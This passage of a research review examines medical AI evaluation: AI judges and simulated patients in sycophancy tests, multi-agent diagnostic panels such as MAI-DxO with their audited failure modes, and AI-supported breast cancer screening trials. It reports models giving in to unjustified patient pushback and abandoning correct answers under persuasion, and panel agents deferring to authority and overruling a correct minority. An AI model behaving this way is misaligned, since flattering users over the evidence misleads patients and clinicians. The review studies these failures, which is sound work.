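Kim and colleagues propose training models to give "yes, but" replies, which acknowledge the user's concern but keep the diagnosis. They saw such replies more often in Gemini models, which changed their answers less, but they did not train a model to give them. Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that such warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

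### AI judges and simulated patients

Most of these experiments are too large for doctors to read every reply, so researchers often use other language models as judges. Peng and colleagues checked their panel of three AI judges most carefully, by having two physicians independently rate 95 conversations. The physicians agreed almost perfectly with the panel on whether the doctor had given in (a kappa of 0.94 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The panel was less reliable on evasive replies. One physician classed 5.3% of the conversations as avoidance and the other 10.5%, but the panel classed none that way. The reported rates of agreeing to unnecessary treatment are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the rates of appropriate refusal may be too high.

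Kim and colleagues' results depend more on the judge. Their judge, o4-mini, was also one of the ten models they tested. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead for the first 500 case reports, the companies stayed in the same order, but every model's Resistance fell by less. The largest drop also came one pushback later for most models outside the Claude family. Resistance is useful because it shows when a model gives way, but that timing partly reflects the choice of judge. The contrast between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

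Two of the experiments did not use AI judges. Guo and colleagues had models choose from fixed options, which are easy to score but less like a conversation. The graded-belief study used software that compares medical terms and counts two names as the same disease if they are similar enough to pass a cutoff. This is more consistent than a judge's opinion, but a different cutoff could change the results.

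Simulated patients are a larger weakness, because nobody has checked them against real patients in these experiments. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients described their symptoms better than real users did, and results with them were a poor predictor of results with real users. The simulated patients in the graded-belief study have a similar fault, since they give detailed histories full of clinical terms. Like the scripted clinicians, they never add a new finding during the argument.

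The simulated patients' persistence is artificial too. In SycoEval-EM, the patient could not accept a refusal however well the doctor explained it, and Kim and colleagues had o4-mini write all four pushbacks at once instead of responding to each reply. Real patients may be less persistent, or more persuasive because they are frightened or in pain. They can also change their minds, but a model that explained its refusal well enough for a real patient to stop asking would get no credit in either experiment.

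## Panels of AI agents that discuss a case

In a multi-agent system, several language model instances, often with specialist roles, exchange messages about a case and produce a joint answer. Each instance is a separate conversation with a model, so one model can play every member of the panel. Disagreement comes from other instances, rather than from a person or a script standing in for one, as in the tests so far.

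Most medical systems follow roughly the same steps.

1. A program or a coordinating model assigns the roles, such as radiologist or surgeon. Some systems choose them afresh for each case, and some have no roles at all.
2. Each agent receives the case and writes an opinion.
3. The agents read one another's messages, or a summary of them, and then agree, object or revise.
4. The discussion continues until the agents agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.
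5. One agent writes the final answer, or the system counts votes.

The idea comes from hospitals, where teams often discuss difficult cases. A second doctor may notice what the first overlooked, a specialist may recognise a disease that a generalist has never seen, and a colleague who objects can stop the others from settling on a diagnosis too early. An AI panel might do the same within minutes.

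### Microsoft's simulated panel

The best-known example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Microsoft described it first in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), and then in a peer-reviewed paper in *Science* in October 2026. In the preprint version, one language model plays five doctors.

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
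- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It starts with only two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. Another model, the Gatekeeper, has the full record and releases a finding only when the panel asks for it specifically. If the panel orders a test that the patient's real doctors never did, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because the panel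 would learn from "not available" that it was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same care.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies for the preprint and objected to eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. That is reassuring, but the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it generates made-up results, and reviewers who check replies one at a time could miss a slight bias towards the correct diagnosis.

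*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main results from the *Science* paper. One set of cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the other from the records of emergency patients admitted to a hospital.

| | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 NEJM cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

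These physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the NEJM cases. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* adds that the physicians worked on the 56 NEJM cases that Microsoft had held back from development, whereas MAI-DxO's 83.2% matches 253 correct out of all 304. The gap in scores is too wide to be explained by the different sets of cases. A bigger limitation, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, is that the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that usually go to specialists or teams. The trial therefore does not show how MAI-DxO compares with the hospital teams it imitates.

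### What the panel adds to the model

GPT-5 might have beaten the physicians without a panel, so the fairest test is to compare the panel with the same model working alone. UA.News and Inc. Russia report figures for three models.

| | Cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | NEJM | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | NEJM | 72% | almost 87% |
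| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

GPT-5 had most of its lead over the physicians without the panel, which added about 13 correct diagnoses in 304 cases. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to GPT-5. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) paraphrases a Microsoft spokesperson's reply that gains naturally shrink as models approach a ceiling, and that the panel also serves to balance accuracy against cost.

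Errors in the reference diagnoses may partly explain why GPT-5.5 scores about 85% with or without the panel. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If the unreviewed cases contain errors at a similar rate, a system that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 85%. However, the reviewed cases may have been unusually doubtful, and some corrections may have been too small to change a score.

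GPT-5.5 fits the ceiling explanation less well on the NEJM cases. It scored lower than GPT-5 alone and gained about 15 points with the panel. But the single models received only a short, basic prompt, while the panel's prompt included instructions to keep several diseases in mind, look for contrary evidence and consider the cost. A single model given those instructions without the simulated discussion might have gained just as much. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from discussion.

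The cost results are better for the panel. GPT-5 alone ordered tests and visits worth an estimated $8,400 per NEJM case, and the MAI-DxO panel cut this by about $3,000. Microsoft puts the panel's test costs at between a third and a half of the physicians', according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Türkiye Gazetesi notes that the system's most accurate setting is not its cheapest, and that a cheaper setting scored about 81%. The costs are estimates based on standard US prices for the tests ordered, and no hospital has achieved these savings in practice.

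### Models from different companies

If one model plays all the doctors, they all have the same gaps in their knowledge. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from different companies diagnose better as a team. It used an existing system called Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), in which three doctor agents take turns proposing and revising a ranked list of diagnoses, and a supervisor decides when to stop and what the final list contains. The doctors had no specialist roles, so only the models differed between teams.

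Each same-vendor team had three copies of one model, either OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mixed team had one copy of each. The cases were 498 from the rare-disease benchmark RareBench and 165 difficult journal reports from DiagnosisArena.

| | RareBench, correct disease first | RareBench, correct disease in top ten | DiagnosisArena, correct disease first |
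|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.6% | 56.4% | 32.1% |
| Best same-vendor team | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.8% |
| Mixed team | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

The mixed team came first in every column, but on DiagnosisArena it beat the best same-vendor team by only one case, 60 to 59. It ranked the correct rare disease first in eight or nine more of the 498 cases than the best single model did. The top-ten result is more convincing. It is also the one that a wider range of knowledge should improve, because a disease can get on the list if any one of the three models generates it.

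Panels made up of copies of one model sometimes did worse than the model alone. On a RareBench subset of 88 cases, Gemini alone listed the correct disease 62 times, and a team of three Geminis did so 52 times. Yuan and colleagues suggest that identical agents reinforce each other's mistakes or together drift away from a correct initial diagnosis.

A weakness of their comparison is that o4-mini supervised every team. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini and Claude each ranked the right disease first in about 20% of cases when working alone. Their same-vendor teams reached 33.9% and 32.7%, close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored alone, so the supervisor may have been supplying its own diagnoses. If so, two of the three "same-vendor" teams were mixed, and the study can't cleanly separate the effect of varied doctor agents from that of a capable supervisor. The main grader was o4-mini too, although Yuan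 and colleagues also used a grader unconnected to the three companies and had a doctor check the 88-case subset.

On three of the four case sets, however, the mixed team missed diagnoses that the best single model or the best same-vendor team had found, in 6.8% to 14.1% of cases. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to several agents agreeing on the wrong disease and overriding the agent that was right. The mixed team still gained more correct diagnoses than it lost.

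### Six systems and 14,400 discussions

Final accuracy doesn't show whether the agents examined the evidence or merely agreed with each other. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduce MedAgentAudit, a method for checking the discussion itself, and apply it to six systems.

| System | Who takes part | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|---|
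| ColaCare | Doctors with fixed roles | A coordinator drafts a conclusion, the doctors review it, and another agent decides |
| MAC | General medical experts | The experts debate until a supervisor finds a consensus |
| HealthcareAgent | General doctors and safety reviewers | One agent combines the diagnosis with reviews of ethics, emergency risk and errors |
| MDAgents | One agent, several experts or several teams, depending on difficulty | A final decision-maker reads their reports |
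| MedAgents | Specialists chosen for the case | A coordinator's report goes back to the specialists until they agree or run out of rounds |
| ReConcile | General medical agents | After discussion, the agents vote, and confident votes count for more |

The questions came from six data sets, three with text only and three with medical images such as X-rays and microscope slides. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from each and ran them through every system four times, each time with a different model. In every run, all members of the panel used the same model. The 14,400 "cases" are therefore 600 questions, each discussed 24 times.

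The panels beat the single model with some combinations of model and data set, but many panels scored lower when the single model was already strong. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so a difference of several points can easily be chance, and the pattern across all the comparisons matters more than any one result.

To find out what went wrong in the discussions, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label problems in 720 transcripts, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten types of failure. Clinicians who read 360 other transcripts found no further types. Gemini 3 Flash then checked each discussion at set points without taking part in it. A case counts as a failure if this automated check found the problem at least once.

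| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating a fact or visual finding that is not there | 16.63% |
| | Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Assigning roles that don't suit the question | 22.71% |
| | Showing no specialist knowledge in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| | Repeating initial views | 98.42% |
| | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
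| Final answer | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.11% |
| | Following an agent because of its role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| | Ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| | Contradicting an earlier round without new facts | 18.53% |

The figure for unsuitable roles covers only systems that choose roles for each case, and the last figure covers only cases with more than one round to compare. In one mismatch, MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist, to interpret a microscope slide from a cervix.

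### From a misreading to a consensus

An early mistake can spread through a panel, as happened in one discussion of a pathology image. One agent chose the correct answer, A, but wrongly described the label on the specimen as a surgical clamp and the picture as a view of an operation. The other agents elaborated on the supposed operation instead of returning to the image, and their discussion moved towards an answer that fitted an operation. In the end, all the agents chose B, which was wrong.

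Checking the agents' first answers would not have revealed the problem, because the first agent had picked the right option. The error was in its description, which the other agents then treated as part of the case. A doctor who saw only the final vote would not have known that any of this had happened.

Repetition, in which an agent restates its position without going back to the evidence, is by far the most common failure. It occurred in 98.42% of cases and 86.89% of individual checks, which shows that agents seldom re-examined the case in extra rounds. Repetition isn't necessarily harmful, because an agent that repeats a correct diagnosis keeps the panel on the right answer. Doctors can't use it to identify which answers to distrust, because it occurred in nearly every case, whether the answer was right or wrong.

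Authority bias occurred when the agent writing the final answer followed another agent because of its title. In a discussion of a pelvic CT scan, two specialist agents still favoured answer A in the second round, but the final agent chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. All the agents ran on the same model, so the radiology agent had no extra training. A title is not a good reason to ignore an agent either. In another case, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the panel kept the majority's view that they were normal.

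The auditor found authority bias in 35.30% of checks at the first synthesis, the step at which one agent combines the opinions, 63.23% at the second and 68.75% at the third. Zhu, Gu and colleagues interpret this as panels increasingly accepting earlier discussion as if someone had verified it. They may be right, but each round's checks cover a different set of cases. Panels stop once they agree, so only disputed cases reach a third round, and in those cases the coordinator may be more likely to defer to an agent's title from the start. Systems that allow several rounds also account for a larger share of the later checks. The researchers would have to follow the same cases through all three rounds to measure a real rise.

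The 5.11% figure for suppressing a correct minority is a share of all cases, including those in which nobody dissented or the dissenter was wrong. The rate among cases with a correct minority could be much higher. If such a minority appeared in 10% of cases, for example, the panels would have overruled it in about half of them. The audit also doesn't count how often a panel rightly overruled a mistaken minority, so it can't show whether giving dissenters more influence would improve accuracy.

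### How reliable the auditor was

Three medical experts checked the auditor on 400 examples. For each type of failure, the researchers selected 20 examples in which the auditor had found it and 20 in which it had not. By majority vote, the experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings and six of the 200 negative ones.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues summarise this as a sensitivity of 96.5% and call the auditor slightly stricter than the experts. For a reader of the failure rates, it is more useful to know that about a quarter of the positive findings were wrong. If the auditor reports a failure in a share f of cases, and the same error rates hold throughout, the corrected share is

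0.76f + 0.03(1 − f).

The first term keeps the 76% of positive findings that the experts accepted, and the second adds the 3% of negative findings that the auditor missed.

| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating initial views | 98.4% | 75% |
| Authority bias, all cases | 28.8% | 24% |
| Authority bias, first synthesis | 35.3% | 29% |
| Authority bias, third synthesis | 68.8% | 53% |
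| Suppressing a correct minority | 5.1% | 6.7% |

By this calculation, rates above about 11% are too high. Lower rates may be too low, because a few misses among thousands of negative findings add up. The ranking of the failures hardly changes, and authority bias still rises between rounds.

The correction is crude because the auditor was better at some checks than at others. The published scores and the 20-and-20 design imply that the experts accepted 19 of its 20 findings of unsuitable roles, but only 12 of its 20 findings of missing specialist knowledge. Correcting for 12 out of 20 would lower the rate of missing specialist knowledge from 43% to about 26%. The correction probably lowers the rate of repetition too much, because most discussions are checked for it several times and a case still counts if only one of the positive findings is right. The true rate is therefore likely to be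 between 75% and 98%.

The experts didn't always agree with each other (their kappa was 0.63), so some of the 48 rejections are matters of judgement. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models being audited, and it may overlook mistakes that it would have made itself.

### When discussion should help

A panel can be more accurate than its members even without discussion. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no diagnosis right, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right in 70% of cases, the same as a single agent. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right in 35.2% of cases, which is worse than a single agent.

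The agents' agreement is also stronger evidence that an answer is right when they judge independently. In the next table, the three agents all give the same answer in some share of cases, because they have learned the same thing or made the same mistake, and judge independently in the rest. Each agent is still right 70% of the time.

| Share of cases with a common answer | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
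|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% |
| Half | 69% | 76% |
| 80% | 87% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

The more alike the agents are, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a diagnosis is correct. This is why three copies of one model are near the bottom of the table. Discussion weakens the evidence even when the models are different, because an agent that has read the others' answers no longer judges independently. The votes before the discussion are therefore better corroboration than a consensus after it, and a system could show both to the doctor.

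If one agent is right and two are wrong, a vote fails, but in a discussion the first agent may still be able to point to a finding that the others missed. This helps only if the agents know different things and correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones. Human teams often meet the first condition, since the surgeon may have examined the patient and the radiologist has spent years reading scans. Agents that share one model and one record differ mainly in their instructions, though the mixed-vendor team came closer to meeting the first condition.

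The second condition is doubtful for language models, because fabricated arguments and groups of physicians often persuaded GPT-4o to abandon correct answers in the experiments described earlier. If only one agent in a panel is correct, it may face the same pressure from the other agents.

ReConcile weights each agent's vote by its confidence, so it relies on agents being more confident when they are right. A correct agent with a confidence of 90 would outvote two wrong agents with 40 each, but lose to two with 60 each. In the persuasion experiments, however, GPT-4o's stated confidence was sometimes almost the same for right and wrong answers. When the weights are that similar, the weighted vote nearly always gives the same result as an ordinary majority vote.

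### People advised by several AIs

A doctor who consults a panel has to decide how much weight to give its agreement. None of the medical experiments covered here tests this, but Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied the same question with non-medical tasks in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 online participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

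Participants each made 50 predictions. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote explanations for their advice. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases, but the trees were wrong on different cases.

With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers gave no further benefit. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task.

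Whether the advisers agreed had a much stronger effect on how people used them. The table covers participants who had three advisers and whose first answer differed from the advisers' majority answer.

| | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous | Switched to a correct majority: one dissent | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissent |
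|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that consensus leads people to rely on AI too much and that a single dissenter relieves the pressure. But the dissenter made people more likely to reject good advice as well as bad, and by about as much. When participants had first disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy in all three tasks was slightly higher after unanimous advice than after advice with one dissenter, though the difference was significant only for income. The cases with a dissenter were also not chosen at random. They were the ones on which the trees disagreed, and they may have differed in difficulty from the rest.

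With five advisers, people improved on their first answers when four advisers agreed, but not when the advisers split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. A narrow split is also weak evidence, so people may have had little to gain from it.

Giving unanimous advice more weight was reasonable here because the researchers had chosen trees that made different mistakes. Doctors who did this with a panel built from a single model would be counting that model's answer several times.

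## Breast cancer screening with AI

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), since one may catch a cancer that the other missed. AI has a longer record in breast screening than in most of medicine. US clinics adopted a first generation of AI tools about 25 years ago, with disappointing results. Two recent European studies of a second generation together included more than half a million women.

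### How programmes measure screening

Screening looks for disease in people without symptoms. In Sweden, women aged 40 to 74 have a mammogram every 18 months to two years. If radiologists find something suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. In double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if they disagree or are unsure, colleagues usually settle the case at a consensus meeting.

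Researchers judge a programme by several measures.

- The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women.
- The recall rate is the share of women called back, most of whom turn out not to have cancer.
- Interval cancers are those that come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round.
- Sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) here equals cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).
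- Specificity is again the share of healthy women cleared, meaning not recalled.

Screening can find cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm. This is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to unnecessary treatment, so a high detection rate is not always good. Interval cancers are a better sign of what screening missed. They also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. However, some of them grew after the mammogram and could not have been found earlier.

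### Computer-aided detection

The first generation of tools, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to assess. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and its use grew quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, as Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) recount in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

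The early studies in favour of CAD mostly measured how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists with and without the software on 120 mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, compared with 16.9%.

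A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with well under 1% in real screening. If the same changes occurred among 2,000 women, ten of whom had cancer, readers would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women. The real figure could differ, because screening had already missed all the cancers in the test once.

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues examined CAD in routine use, with data on 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. The 271 radiologists who read them used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

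| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the Fenton study, specificity fell significantly and biopsies rose by about 20%, while the changes in sensitivity and detection could easily be due to chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer, close to what the early reader test would have suggested. But only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the study could have missed a real improvement in sensitivity. Many of the radiologists were also new to the software.

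Inexperience with CAD is unlikely to explain the larger study's results, because Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with it and still found no benefit. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, and the odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times as high with it (interval 0.29 to 0.97). The study did not randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without CAD, and the researchers advise caution about this subgroup, so the comparison is better evidence that CAD did not help than that it did harm.

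### Thousands of false marks

In the most optimistic case, according to Lehman and colleagues, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 99% of these marks would still pursue 20 to 40 false leads to find one extra cancer.

A single mark is therefore almost no evidence of cancer, and radiologists are nearly always right to dismiss it. But a radiologist who routinely dismisses marks could easily dismiss one that correctly flags a cancer. Radiologists may have learned to disregard the software by the time of the second study, which might explain why specificity fell in the first study but not in the second, though neither study tested this.

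Radiologists can also be misled when a tool fails to mark an abnormality, as may have happened in the Nottingham eye-tracking study. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible abnormalities suspicious if CAD had not marked them. A tool can therefore lower sensitivity even when its users ignore most of its marks.

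### The Swedish trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used an AI system called Transpara to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
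3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas. The marks stay hidden at first, and radiologists have instructions to turn them on at the end of their reading.
4. Radiologists recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
5. For everyone else, they clear the woman, recall her or take the case to a consensus meeting.

Hiding the marks should help radiologists form their own opinion, which is sensible because radiologists in the Dratsch experiment often followed wrong suggestions. But the screening radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so they already knew whether the AI had rated a woman as low or high risk.

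Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms. The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group. These examinations then had ordinary double reading, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group, so the results include the effect of the failures, as results in a hospital would.

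*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
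| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, a far better ratio than with CAD. They also did 44.2% fewer readings, though the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller.

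The Swedish sensitivities are lower than those in the US studies, but the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers for about two years, while Lehman and colleagues counted them for at most 12 months. Longer follow-up gives more missed cancers time to appear, so sensitivity is comparable only between groups followed for the same length of time.

### Fewer interval cancers, perhaps

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a preset margin of 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. A press release carried by ecancer presented the 12% as an established reduction, which goes beyond the evidence. Gommers and colleagues told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough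 to show superiority.

The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without. The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The drop in interval cancers therefore doesn't account for the other 65.

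Most of the 76 extra cancers may be ones that double reading would find at the next round, in which case AI found them earlier. Some may be overdiagnosed, and some of the difference may be chance. The rise in sensitivity can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the formula counts a harmless cancer found at screening as a success. The types of cancer offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (the abnormal cells had not invaded nearby tissue), with no increase in the lowest grade. If radiologists found fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round, that would be better evidence that they had found the extra ones early.

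A fall of 12% is also well below what standalone tests might lead people to expect. DenseBreast-info, an educational website, cites retrospective studies in which AI identified 27% to 58% of interval cancers on earlier mammograms that radiologists had cleared. But in screening, flagging a cancer helps only if a radiologist then recalls the woman. About 5,300 women in the AI group would have received the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women across all scores. They must have cleared most of the women with the top score, probably including some whose cancers the AI had flagged.

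### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to read it in ordinary software or in a viewer with an AI called Vara MG. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one radiologist submitted their report through the AI viewer.

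The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these clear, the AI showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then keep or change the decision.

Radiologists could see the AI's "normal" labels before choosing a viewer. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer and switched to ordinary software for the rest, partly because the ordinary software had features that helped with difficult cases. This can distort a comparison between readings with and without AI. Suppose the AI labels 600 of 1,000 examinations normal, and all six cancers are among the other 400. A radiologist reads the 600 and half of the 400 in the AI viewer, and the other 200 without AI.

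| | Examinations | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI viewer | 800 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Ordinary software | 200 | 3 | 15 |

The radiologist found every cancer with either viewer, yet the AI appears to have cut detection by three-quarters. This apparent difference disappears when comparing only examinations without the "normal" label, where the detection rate is 3 in 200 with both viewers. The real imbalance in labels was much smaller, with 59.4% of the AI group's examinations labelled "normal" and 53.3% of the others.

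Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of this behaviour. They adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the examination, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
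| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall rates did not differ significantly. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was less than half as large, and the AI group had a higher recall rate. The adjustment was necessary, but both conclusions depend heavily on whether it was done correctly. An unrecorded factor, such as a radiologist's impression that an image would be hard to read, could still have biased the result.

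To check for bias, Eisemann and colleagues ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. The estimate was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They take this as a sign that no bias remained, but the interval is so wide that the check could have missed a bias large enough to account for more than half of the reported gain.

PRAIM's safety net gives more direct evidence, because the study recorded what radiologists did after each alert. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their decision in 1,077. Of these, 541 led to recalls and 204 to cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 examinations with an alert. CAD's thousands of false marks were not counted in quite the same way, but the difference is very large. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though that is certain only where the second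 radiologist had not also flagged the woman. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. The radiologists and the AI evidently made different mistakes, which complementarity requires, but neither PRAIM nor MASAI compared their joint result with AI screening alone.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common form of in situ breast cancer, made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The PRAIM paper has no results for interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to measure.

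### What changed between the generations

CAD's failure and modern AI's success may not be due to algorithm quality alone, because the studies also differ in how radiologists and software divided the work and in which outcomes researchers measured. Readers' ordinary recall rates differed too, from around one woman in ten in the US studies to about one in fifty in the Swedish studies.

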